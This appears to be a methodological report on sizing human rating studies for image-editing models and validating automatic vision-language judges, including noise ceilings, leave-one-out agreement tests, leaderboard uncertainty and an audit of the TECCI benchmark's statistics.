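Every design has 900 ratings, so the raters' slips average out equally well. The designs differ in how much their results depend on which photographs the team happened to choose. If model A is good at clocks and the sample contains too many of them, ten raters per photograph will measure its lead on clocks precisely but provide no information about faces.

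With T ratings per model and K raters per photograph, the squared standard error is 2 × (0.5K + 0.6) / T, which rises with K. Noisier raters bring the standard errors for different panel sizes closer together, but larger panels never become the better choice.

Majority voting doesn't change this. Suppose model A's edit is better in 60% of pairs and each rater picks the better edit 82% of the time. With one vote on each of 900 pairs, model A gets about 56% of the votes, which is 3.9 standard errors above an even split. With three votes on each of 300 pairs, it wins about 58% of the majority verdicts, which is only 2.9 standard errors above an even split.

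Larger panels do make sense when photographs are expensive. Someone has to find each one, write an instruction and run the models. If preparing a photograph costs as much as having c raters judge it, the best panel size is:

√(c × residual variance / photograph-by-model variance)

With the variances above, three raters are best when c is 7.5. If the photographs and instructions come from an existing benchmark and the edits cost little, one rater is enough.

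A small rater pool also reduces the benefit of using more photographs. If the same eight people do all the rating and the rater-by-model variance is 0.04, as in the earlier example, the three standard errors become 0.112, 0.121 and 0.150. Going from three raters per photograph to one then helps very little, and recruiting more people would help more.

### Studies that seem to disagree

Researchers appear to give contradictory advice on how many ratings to collect per item. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item. Using three translators' ratings of each of 181 documents, they simulated translation studies with either one translator per document or two translators per document and half as many documents. Rankings were consistently more stable with one translator per document.

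Each simulated study used newly drawn documents to keep the comparison fair. If two double-rated studies had used the same documents, they would have had more ratings in common and looked more stable for that reason alone.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In simulations based on seven datasets of human judgements, such as how toxic online comments are, five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make it easier to detect a real difference between models.

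But their study answers a different question. Its models rate items themselves, as an automatic toxicity detector does, rather than making items for people to rate, and the better model is the one whose ratings are closer to people's. In the simulations, model A draws its ratings from the same distribution as the human raters, so it is as good as a model can be, and model B is a slightly distorted copy of model A.

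The choice of measure also matters. Mean absolute error averages, over all items, the distance between the model's average rating and people's average rating. Random errors don't cancel as they would in an ordinary average, because an error in either direction adds to the distance.

Suppose individual ratings of an item have a standard deviation of one point. Model A's true averages match people's exactly, and model B's are 0.2 points too high on every item. With 2,500 ratings from people and 2,500 from each model, the expected results are:

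| Ratings per item | Items | Measured error, model A | Measured error, model B | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.21 | about 3 |

With one rating per item, noise makes the perfect model look almost as bad as the flawed one. Comparing two image editors' average scores avoids this problem. Even among the measures that Homan and colleagues tested, one worked better with more items and fewer ratings per item. It counts the items on which each model came closer to the human average.

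#### Changing only the measure

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, provide the clearest evidence that the measure can reverse the advice. They ran similar simulations with categories, such as toxic or not toxic, and scored the same simulated answers in several ways. Accuracy checks whether the model's most common answer to an item matches people's. Total variation compares the full shares of each answer, so a 60:40 split counts as different from a 90:10 split. With toxicity data and a budget of 2,500 responses, the better model came out ahead this often:

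| Responses per item | Items | Ahead on accuracy | Ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

With one response per item, accuracy and total variation are equivalent, because two single answers either match or differ. As panels grow and the number of items falls, accuracy gets steadily worse. Its lowest figures probably include many ties, which are common with so few items. Total variation worsens at first and then improves, because large panels measure the shares of answers well.

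The best number of responses also depends on the number of answer options, because a single response is a poor guide to the most common answer when there are many options. In simulations where one answer was more common than the rest, the best number of responses for accuracy was 1 with two options, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve.

The way these studies simulate models probably favours large panels as well. Model B is a distorted copy of model A, so it is never truly better on any item. Real editing models have different strengths, and testing them on more photographs averages out those differences. Riley and colleagues used real translation systems, whose ranking varied a lot between documents. It is hard to say how much of the disagreement this explains, because none of the simulations included two models with different strengths.

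#### Keeping track of raters

Both sets of simulations treated the responses to each item as coming from new people, but real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling real ratings linked to individual raters.

One of their datasets contains 350 chatbot conversations, and all 123 raters judged the safety of every conversation. When the researchers kept track of raters across conversations, the best number of raters per conversation for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100, the largest number they tried. For toxic comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20, it rose from 9 to 20. The budget needed to detect the difference between models also rose, from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy and some other measures.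 But for accuracy on these comments, one rater per comment was still best.

For image studies, this is mainly a reason to enlarge the rater pool. When every rater judges every conversation, adding raters means collecting more ratings of each conversation. A study that gives different photographs to different people can use 100 raters but collect only one rating per photograph.

None of these four studies used image edits. Homan and colleagues explain that their method could be adapted to generative models by simulating the ratings that each model's outputs receive. If the models were then compared by the difference between their average ratings, the formula at the start of this section would apply, and it would be better to add images than raters per image. A pilot study in which several people judge the same photographs would show how large the variances are for a particular task.

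### Designs by purpose

The best way to spend 900 ratings per model depends on what the researchers want to learn:

| Purpose | Raters per image | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models | 1 | 900 |
| Rank models and check agreement | 1, plus a second rater for 150 images | 750 |
| Label individual images | About 6, if single-rater reliability is 0.40 | 150 |
| Find the images that divide people | 20 to 50 | 18 to 45 |
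| Estimate alpha | 2 to 5 | 180 to 450 |

When the goal is to rank models, the same person should judge every model's edit of a photograph, even if each photograph gets only one rater. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving raters equal shares of the work, although this made the rankings more stable for German and less stable for Chinese. They recommend, less strongly, rescaling each rater's scores to the same mean and spread, so that people who use the whole scale don't have more influence than those who use only the middle.

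**Checking agreement on a subset.** A study with only one rating per photograph can't report alpha, and careless raters are harder to notice. Adding a second rater for some of the photographs solves this with little loss of precision. If 600 photographs have one rater and 150 have two, the standard error is 0.053, compared with 0.049 for 900 single ratings and 0.068 for panels of three. For a two-way vote, an alpha of 0.50 from 150 items has an interval of about 0.36 to 0.64, which is narrow enough to reveal a task that badly confuses raters.

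The researchers should choose the 150 photographs at random before seeing any answers, because a subset of difficult cases would give a misleading alpha. They should also vary which raters overlap, so the result doesn't depend on a few pairs of people. When comparing the models, they should average the two ratings so each photograph counts once.

Picking the best edits or training an automatic judge requires a reliable label for each image, so the Spearman-Brown formula determines the panel size. When raters vote between two edits, researchers can ask three people first and add two more only if they disagree. The majority is always the same as with five votes, because two extra votes cannot overturn a result of three to zero. If every rater picks the better edit 82% of the time, 44% of pairs need the extra votes, and the average is 3.9 votes per pair instead of five. Researchers should calculate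 alpha from the first three votes only, because the pairs with five votes are the ones that caused disagreement.

The number of raters needed to measure the spread of opinion depends on how much detail the researchers need. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained language models on a text dataset with 100 judgements per item. Most of the improvement in predicting the share of people who gave each answer came from the first ten annotators, but the models needed labels from about 20 to 50 to identify which items divided people.

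These figures may not apply to images, but estimating a vote share precisely also takes a large panel. If ten people split evenly over an edit, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points, and with 50 people it is still 14. Researchers who only want to know the average level of disagreement across images, not which images people disagree about, need just two raters per image.

The split between raters and images has little effect on the margin around alpha. With 900 votes and an alpha of 0.50, the margin is about 0.08 for two raters on each of 450 pairs, 0.07 for three on each of 300, and 0.07 to 0.08 for five on each of 180. Eldesokey and colleagues found that alpha settled down at four to five annotators. The pool needs at least that many, but each image can be rated by fewer.

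### Public voting leaderboards

Some public websites use the one-rating design at a very large scale. Visitors to Arena (2026) ask for an edit, see results from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By 16 November 2026, its image-editing leaderboard had 32,025,912 votes on 64 models. Each item is typically one visitor's own request and gets one vote, so alpha can't be calculated. The site instead reports uncertainty in the models' scores and ranks.

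Arena, formerly LMArena, converts the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. It now calculates confidence intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap, partly for speed. Arena has also introduced a "rank spread" for each model. This works like the rank ranges in the previous section, except that one model counts as better than another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap.

Arena's leaderboard of 22 May 2026 gave five models the same range of possible ranks, second to sixth. Their scores ranged from 1387 to 1392, with margins of 3 to 8 points, although one model had 6,068 votes and another 518,340. Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious way to compare models. Two models with margins of 4 points each must be more than 8 points apart before their intervals separate, whereas a direct test would find a significant difference at about 6 points if their errors are independent.

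The ranking table from November shows each model's score and cost per image, but no margins of error or rank spreads. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare is second with 1,484 points and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst is third with 1,481. A three-point lead corresponds to about 50.4% of the votes. If the margins of error are similar to those in May, the two models are tied.

More votes don't remove a bias that voters share. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in one type of chat comparison, people favoured the answer on the left. Arena added a term for this bias to its ranking model for text and three other categories. It also removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

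The company Artificial Analysis uses a more controlled design. Each editing instruction comes with a picture from a curated set, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Most of the 79 models listed on its *Image Editing Leaderboard* in September 2026 had a margin of 7 to 10 points. The leaderboard combines votes from people recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, with public votes cast before 2026.

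Artificial Analysis states that its intervals treat every vote as independent and may be "slightly narrow" if votes from the same person or prompt are related. For a claim about new prompts, the intervals could be much too narrow. The top model had 17,423 votes. Suppose these were spread evenly over 500 prompts, and votes on the same prompt had an alpha of 0.2, similar to the level implied by ATune's figures. The formula for effective votes would then give only about 2,200 independent votes. The margin of error would grow from 8 points to about 22, and adding more votes on the same prompts would barely reduce it.

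The rank ranges on the two sites are also not comparable. Artificial Analysis gives MAI-Image-2.6-Flash a range of fourth to fifth, but Arena's overlap rule would give it third to seventh from the same published intervals. The range for FLUX.2 [dev] is misleading. Its score is exactly 1000 with a margin of zero, apparently because it is the fixed reference point for the scale, so its range is a single rank, 44th. Another model with a score of 1000 has a range of 39th to 48th.

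The two leaderboards even rank MAI-Image-2.6 and GPT Image 2 in opposite orders. Artificial Analysis puts MAI-Image-2.6 13 points ahead of GPT Image 2 at its "high" setting. On Arena, GPT Image 2 leads by 35 points despite running at its "medium" setting. The sites collected their votes over different periods, with different requests and voters. For someone choosing between these editors, the most useful comparison is the one whose pictures and instructions are closest to their own.

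## Testing automatic judges against human ratings

A few people can judge several hundred edits, but a developer may need scores for tens of thousands. Many teams therefore use an automatic judge, usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. *TECCI* includes an automatic rater, and the ATune study used nine automatic judges as well as its human raters. Researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with a small panel's ratings. Noise in those ratings limits how closely any judge can agree with them.

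### The noise ceiling

Imagine a perfect judge that gives every image the average score the whole rater pool would give it. Call that score T. The panel's average is Y = T + e, where e is the error from asking only a few people. If e is unrelated to T, the covariance of T and Y is simply the variance of T, so:

correlation = Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y)) = √(panel reliability)

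At a single-rater reliability of 0.40, even this perfect judge would have an expected correlation of only 0.63 with one rater. A panel of three has a reliability of 0.67, which raises the expected correlation to 0.82. The perfect judge's expected correlation is called the noise ceiling. A judge can exceed it by luck in a small sample, but not on average.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the same ceiling for software that grades essays and shows that it approximately holds for kappa with squared weights. In one simulation, two noisy raters had a kappa of 0.48 with each other, but a perfect grader reached 0.80 against their average. Software can therefore agree with the average of two people more closely than they agree with each other, although papers often treat agreement between two people as the ceiling.

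A judge that is only as accurate as one rater has a lower expected correlation, √(single-rater reliability × panel reliability). These are the values for a single-rater reliability of 0.40:

| Raters in the reference panel | Perfect judge | Judge as accurate as one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The gap between the columns can be large. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used the average of 80 raters as its reference, which gave a ceiling of 0.99, but a single trained rater's correlation with that average was only about 0.60. An automatic judge could therefore match a single trained rater and still fall far short of the ceiling.

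The ceiling also shows when a low score is not mainly due to noisy ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe the places in images looked, and single ratings had a reliability of 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling was still 0.737. The automatic estimates reached 0.262, so most of the shortfall came from the model.

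When the number of ratings varies between images, researchers can use a formula from Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*:

ceiling = √(1 − N / V)

V is the variance of the images' average ratings. N is the variance among an image's ratings divided by its number of ratings, averaged over all images. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

The ceiling is worth calculating separately for each type of image. In Cumlin's example, an automatic judge of speech quality had a correlation of 0.87 with people's ratings overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, its correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling to 0.70. People rated those recordings less reliably, but the judge was also much further below the ceiling.

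Some researchers lower the ceiling further to account for an unstable judge. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which predicts how authentic images look to people, multiplies the reliability of the human averages by the reliability of the model's predictions before taking the square root. This adjustment helps explain a low correlation, but it is too lenient for deciding whether to use a judge, because a judge whose answers change from run to run is less useful.

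### Comparing the judge with people fairly

Suppose any two raters have a correlation of 0.40 with each other, and an automatic judge has a correlation of 0.52 with the average of three raters. According to the table, another rater from the same pool would also be expected to reach 0.52 against that average. The judge's correlation is higher than 0.40 only because the judge is compared with an average instead of a single rater.

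The same problem affects majority votes, and it can hide the fact that a judge is clearly worse than people. In the earlier "uniform" example, each rater picks the better edit 82% of the time, and two raters agree on 70% of pairs. Another such rater would match a majority of three on 76% of pairs. A judge that picks the better edit only 74% of the time would match that majority on 70% of pairs. The unfair comparison would make this judge look as good as a person, because two raters also agree on 70%.

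Researchers can also make the opposite mistake by comparing each rater with a majority that includes that rater's own vote. In the same example, raters would match such a majority 85% of the time, so an equally good automatic judge would look nine points worse. Cumlin found a similar distortion in ratings of speech clips. The average ratings from half the raters had a correlation of 0.72 with the averages from all of them, but 0.30 with the averages from the other half.

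A leave-one-out comparison avoids both mistakes:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. Average the other raters' scores, or take their majority vote.
3. Compare the judge with this reference, and compare the rater who was set aside with the same reference on the same items.
4. Repeat for every rater and average the results.

With panels of five, both the judge and the person face a reference of four people.

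Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this comparison into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They exclude each annotator in turn and check, for each item, whether the judge or the excluded annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A draw counts in favour of both. The judge "wins" against an annotator if its share of favourable items is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. The allowance means that a judge slightly worse than people can pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

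Their test suits studies in which the same few people judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to larger rater pools. It repeatedly draws a human panel for each item, replaces one member with the automatic judge, and tests whether agreement in the mixed panels is at least about as high as in the all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough.

Even a fair average agreement score can hide where an automatic judge fails. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that when two people disagree on a yes/no question, a coin toss always matches one of them. A test set with many such items therefore makes a poor judge look no worse than people. In one of their tests, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Alpha was 0.70 among five human annotators and 0.72 between the model's answers and the human majority. On the 58% of items where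 all five people agreed, their alpha was 1.00, but the model's was only 0.83.

That gap exaggerates the judge's weakness, because the human raters are guaranteed a score of 1.00 on items chosen for their agreement. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with them on some of those items too. A fairer test would set one rater aside, select the items on which the others agree, and compare how often the judge and the set-aside rater match the others on those items.

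### A judge that seemed to beat its annotators

Some image generators write a short planning text, called a think block, before they draw. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) studied what this text contributes by replacing it with alternatives such as irrelevant padding or a correct description of the subject. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored each image from 0 to 2 on how well it showed the intended subject. To test this judge, four annotators independently scored 168 of the images.

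| Comparison | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All four annotators | Fleiss' kappa | 0.350 |
| Two annotators, average over pairs | Kappa, squared weights | 0.531 |
| Judge and one annotator | Kappa, squared weights | 0.532 to 0.581 |
| Judge and the annotators' majority | Kappa, squared weights | 0.729 |
| One annotator and the mean of the other three | Correlation | 0.587 to 0.657 |
| Judge and the mean of all four | Correlation | 0.698 |

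The judge agrees with individual annotators about as well as they agree with each other, averaging 0.556 against their 0.531 on the same coefficient. The main text makes the judge look far more consistent than people by comparing its 0.729 with the annotators' 0.350. The judge's kappa, unlike the annotators' Fleiss' kappa, gives credit for near misses. The 0.729 is also higher because it measures agreement with the majority rating.

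The correlations are closer to a leave-one-out comparison, but the judge is compared with four people and each annotator with three. Assuming a single-rater reliability of about 0.53, the extra person raises the judge's correlation by about 3%. Against three people, the judge's correlation would be about 0.68, still slightly above the best annotator's. With 168 images, a lead that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose equal numbers of images at each of the judge's scores, which may have raised its correlation by making those scores more varied than usual.

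Xu and colleagues conclude that replacing the automatic judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable, and their data support this conclusion for scoring individual images.

### The result depends on who is on the panel

An automatic judge's score also depends on whose ratings it is compared with. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) developed an automatic method for identifying the cultural values that generated images convey, such as equality or hierarchy. Several models look for visual evidence in an image and vote on whether it supports each of 12 value orientations. For 60 images, three people per image reviewed the same evidence. The method matched their majority on 84.2% of decisions.

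Five people had reviewed 20 of these images, so the researchers could form ten different panels of three. The images and the method's answers stayed the same, but the method's agreement with the majority ranged from 78.8% to 86.2% depending on the panel. With 12 decisions per image, that is a difference of 18 decisions out of 240. Any two of these panels shared at least one reviewer, so separate panels might have differed more.

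The published 95% interval for all 60 images, 80.7% to 87.5%, comes from resampling only the images, so it leaves out this variation between panels. A competing judge that scored three points higher with another panel would not necessarily be better. Researchers should test competing judges against the same raters and use the two-way bootstrap.

The evidence that reviewers saw mattered even more. The method's kappa with human annotators was 0.65 when they reviewed evidence that its own models had found in each image. It fell to 0.45 when the same annotators reviewed a different list, which models had drawn up from the written scenario without seeing the image. Part of the higher agreement therefore came from giving people and models the same candidate evidence.

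### Similar averages can hide different judgements

In *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation*, Liu, Weingord and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic judge on 100 edits made by gpt-image-1. Five people from a pool of 25 rated each edit from 1 to 7 on 12 factors, such as whether the lighting matched and whether the edit was complete. The judge, based on GPT-5-mini, rated the edits on the same factors.

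For individual edits, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.249 to 0.315 with the human averages, depending on which of three prompts it used. The paper reports strong alignment with people mainly because the average scores were similar, but averages can match even when the judge and people disagree about every edit. Across all edits and factors, the judge averaged 6.24 and people averaged 5.65.

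The judge also did poorly on pairs of edits whose average human ratings differed by more than two points, which should have been easy to rank. It ranked them in the same order as people 40% to 52% of the time, and the paper gives 50% as the rate for random answers. If the calculation counted ties in the judge's scores as errors, these figures somewhat understate its agreement with people.

Noise in the human ratings cannot explain much of this. Even with a single-rater reliability of 0.20, the average of five ratings would have a ceiling of 0.75. For the ceiling to be 0.315, single-rater reliability would have to be about 0.02, which would mean the raters hardly agreed at all.

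Small average errors can mislead in the same way. About 79% of the judge's scores were within one point of the human average, but most human averages were close together. Based on the published standard deviations, giving every edit the overall human average for each factor would produce a mean squared error of about 0.9, compared with 1.75 for the judge using the paper's main prompt.

With the most detailed prompt, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of whether the edit matched the instruction, but only 0.09 for texture and detail. Researchers could use this judge as a rough check on instruction following, but these results do not justify using it to score texture.

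Since all 100 edits came from one model, the study also cannot show whether the judge would rank different editors correctly.

### What human-level agreement does not show

A judge that matches people is not necessarily right, because it may simply share their biases, such as a taste for vivid colours.

Agreement among automatic judges doesn't show that they match human judgment. Lyu and colleagues asked three people and three models which of two images expressed a given value more strongly, with "about the same" as a third option. Pairs of models agreed 74% of the time and pairs of people 54%, but the models' majority matched the human majority on only 38% of the 60 image pairs. Most of the mismatches involved ties. The human majority rated 30 image pairs "about the same", while the models' majority did so for five. When the human majority chose an image, the models' majority chose the same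 one in 22 of 30 cases.

A judge that agrees with human raters as well as another human would can also be biased towards a particular image model. Suppose two editing models are equally good, the variance of true quality is 0.4, and a human rater and the judge each have an error variance of 0.6. The judge's expected correlation with a panel of three is 0.516. If the judge also gives one model's edits an extra 0.2 points, the correlation falls only to 0.514. An ordinary validation study would not detect that change, but 0.2 points could decide a close ranking.

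Xu and colleagues argue that some bias is harmless in their study because they only compare conditions. If the judge overrates images from every think block by the same amount, the bias cancels out, as a rater's strictness does when the same people judge two editing models. But their first check could not establish that the bias was equal. It found no significant differences in bias between the eight conditions, but with 21 images in each, it would have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 points on the two-point range.

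They therefore ran a second study, in which two annotators scored images for 40 new prompts under four conditions. The judge scored a correct description of the subject 0.38 points above the generator's own think block, while the annotators scored it only 0.03 points above. Each difference has a standard error of 0.11. The judge therefore appears to have favoured the correct description by about 0.35 points, but the evidence is moderate because this discrepancy was the largest of four and is only 2.2 standard errors from zero. A second automatic judge provides some support. The first judge's scores had also shown a 0.13-point advantage on another generator, which disappeared when the second judge scored the same images. The researchers dropped both claims of superiority.

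Researchers can check a judge for this kind of bias by having people and the judge score the same edits from both models, then subtracting the gap between the models in the human scores from the gap in the judge's scores. This estimate of the bias needs its own confidence interval. In the earlier example with 300 photographs and three raters per photograph, its margin of error would be about 0.14 points if the judge's random errors were as large as one rater's and no rater favoured either model. The human ratings alone would measure the gap between the models with a margin of error of 0.13 points.

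A human study large enough to approve a judge for a close comparison is therefore usually large enough to settle that comparison without the judge. The judge saves work if the team can reuse it for later comparisons, but it may rate a new editing model too high or too low because of that model's style, so the team would need to check for bias again.

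## Auditing a published benchmark of five editing models

Agrawal and colleagues at Google published TECCI in June 2026. They report more about their human ratings than most image studies do, so an outsider can check many of their conclusions. The benchmark has 7,550 editing instructions for 1,934 new photographs, which one of the researchers took. They wrote 530 instructions by hand, one per photograph, and had Gemini 3 Pro write five for each of the other photographs.

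Human raters judged edits for 1,315 of the instructions. Of these, 265 were written by hand, each for a different photograph, and 1,050 were generated automatically for a shared set of 210 photographs. The study compared five models: Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, xAI's Grok Imagine Pro, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Five trained raters scored every edit from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and an edit succeeded overall if it averaged at least 4.5 on each. In a separate study, three raters viewed each pair of edits side by side and chose the one they preferred.

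### Agreement after filtering

The paper gives interval alpha for each model and criterion:

| Model | Instruction following | Preservation | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.585 | 0.600 | 0.545 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.660 | 0.624 | 0.609 |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 0.625 | 0.599 | 0.564 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 0.573 | 0.633 | 0.506 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.617 | 0.504 | 0.558 |

The 15 values average 0.587, which the paper reports as 0.58. Each value measures how well raters agree about one model's edits, so one weak model has not inflated them. All 15 fall below Krippendorff's thresholds. But the Spearman-Brown formula gives the panels' average scores a reliability of about 0.81 to 0.90, even with only four to five ratings per edit after filtering.

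The filter removed raters whose scores correlated below 0.1, presumably with the other raters' scores, which eliminated 10 to 17% of the ratings. Before filtering, two ratings picked at random would both have come from the raters who were kept 69 to 81% of the time. If the removed scores were unrelated to anyone else's but had a similar mean and spread, all other pairs would have agreed no more than by chance, and alpha before filtering would have been about 0.40 to 0.48.

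Removing these raters was probably right. A rater who agreed with the others as closely as the remaining raters did would be expected to correlate at about 0.7 with the average of four colleagues. After rating a few dozen edits, such a rater would be very unlikely to fall below 0.1 by chance.

Filtering out difficult items is harder to justify. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of AI-written email subject lines for a counselling service, alpha rose from below 0.667 to 0.70 after the researchers dropped 116 of 253 subject lines because raters disagreed about them. TECCI kept its difficult edits, but its alpha describes only the raters who passed the filter. Another team that trained five new people and kept all their ratings should expect a lower alpha.

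### Do the success rates separate the models?

The table shows the results of both studies. The margins are 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/1,315), where p is the success rate, assuming every edit is independent.

| Model | Overall success | 95% margin | Elo, hand-written instructions | Elo, automatic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 22.3% | ±2.2 | 1045 | 1031 |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 20.0% | ±2.2 | 987 | 998 |
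| Nano Banana 2 | 19.7% | ±2.1 | 1055 | 1036 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 16.7% | ±2.0 | 941 | 967 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.7% | ±1.3 | 971 | 969 |

All five models carried out the same instructions, and when one model fails an instruction, another often fails it too. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error of the gap between two models from the difference in their scores on each item, which makes the comparison more precise.

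The shared photographs have the opposite effect. If Grok handles a street scene badly, it may fail on all five instructions for it. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The squared standard error grows by the same kind of factor as in the formula for effective votes. Here, the number of instructions per photograph replaces the number of raters, and alpha becomes the correlation between the two models' score differences on the same photograph. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median of 1.88 and a maximum of 31.5 for this factor across nine pairs of language models, so researchers need to calculate it separately for each pair of models.

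TECCI's published averages do not reveal either correlation. The next table assumes 0.3 between two models' results on the same instruction and 0.2 between differences on the same photograph:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin, independent edits | Margin, same instructions | Margin, same instructions and shared photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro and Grok | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
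| Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Grok and Seedream | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro and Seedream | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Seedream and GPT Image 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Five models make ten pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pair, including those that researchers might not report. With the margins in the last column, Holm's method applied to all ten pairs leaves five clear differences: every other model beats GPT Image 1.5, and Nano Banana Pro beats Seedream. Nano Banana Pro could rank first to third, Grok and Nano Banana 2 first to fourth, and Seedream second to fourth.

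Even these ranges are probably too narrow because they don't account for the choice of raters. Agrawal and colleagues give the number of raters per edit but not the size of the pool. If a few people did most of the rating, their tastes could easily account for a gap of two or three points.

The check from Narayanan's study of news summaries, which measures how much of the variation lies between systems, leads to a similar conclusion. About 2.5% of the variation in TECCI's pass/fail results lies between models, compared with 0.06% expected by chance. Without GPT Image 1.5, the figure falls to about 0.25%. The panel can tell models apart, but most of the evidence for that comes from GPT Image 1.5.

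Claims about types of photograph are less certain still. The paper reports that models struggle most with architecture and nature. Each category has 150 automatic instructions but only 30 photographs. If a model had a success rate of 20% and its results on the same photograph had a correlation of 0.2, the gap between its scores in two categories would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The formula for this margin may also be unreliable with so few photographs, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such standard formulas for fewer than a few hundred data points.

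### The pass mark of 4.5

The edits' average scores cluster around 4 on all three criteria, so a pass mark of 4.5 is demanding. To reach it, five raters can deduct no more than two points in total. Three 5s and two 4s pass, but two 5s and three 4s fail.

Suppose 60% of the rater pool would give an edit a 5 on one criterion and the other 40% would give it a 4. The pool's average is 4.6, so the edit should pass, but a panel of five would pass it only 68% of the time. If this holds for all three criteria and the scores are independent, the edit passes all three only 32% of the time. Requiring three passes therefore makes the overall success rate especially sensitive to noise when scores are near the pass mark.

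Removing raters also changes how easily an edit passes. With four raters, two 5s and two 4s average exactly 4.5, the pass mark, and the same edit passes 82% of the time on one criterion. With three raters, it passes 65% of the time. This difference would matter if the filter removed more ratings from one model's edits than from another's. The paper's formula accepts an average of exactly 4.5, but its text requires the average to exceed 4.5, which would cut the four-rater pass rate from 82% to 48%.

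Agrawal and colleagues chose a threshold of 4.5 after looking at samples from all the models. They tried other thresholds and found that the ranking varied only modestly between 3 and 4.5. That is reassuring about GPT Image 1.5's low success rate but not about the winner, because a modest variation could reorder three models within 2.6 points of each other. Average scores with confidence intervals would show whether Nano Banana Pro's lead depends on the threshold.

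The claim that no model exceeds 22% also depends on the pass mark. The highest rate is in fact 22.3%, and it counts only edits that a panel found nearly flawless on every criterion. Many edits that fell short of this standard may still be good enough to use.

### A different question and a different winner

Raters in the side-by-side study were told to imagine using an editing tool and to click on the image they would prefer to see. Nano Banana 2 came first, 10 Elo points ahead of Nano Banana Pro on the hand-written instructions and 5 points ahead on the automatic ones. With leads this small, it would win about 51% of the votes between the two, so a user would hardly notice the difference.

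The published 99% margins are 6 or 7 points for every model on both sets of instructions. If they are right, the 10-point lead is statistically significant at the 5% level and the 5-point lead is not. But it is odd that the margins are so similar across the two sets. If raters compared the same edits as in the rating study, each pair of models received 3,150 votes on the automatic instructions and 795 on the hand-written ones. Treating the votes as independent and ignoring ties gives margins of about 6 and 13 points. Even if raters had compared edits for all 530 hand-written instructions, the margin would be about 9 points. Frequent ties could narrow these margins, but the paper does not report how many there were. Raters had a single "Equally Good/Bad" button, so their answers don't distinguish two good edits from two bad ones.

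Larger gaps are more convincing. Both Nano Banana models beat each of the other three on both sets. The smallest lead was 33 points, which corresponds to about 55% of the votes. Grok and Nano Banana 2 had almost the same success rate, but Nano Banana 2 would get 55 to 60% of the votes against Grok. Voters may have cared about qualities that the three criteria didn't cover, or about differences too small or too far below the pass mark to change the success rate.

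GPT Image 1.5 benefited most from the change of question, which let it catch up with Seedream. Its weakness was preservation, where only 9.6% of its edits passed. Someone choosing the more appealing picture may forgive an altered background that would make the edit fail in the rating study.

#### GPT Image 1.5 on other leaderboards

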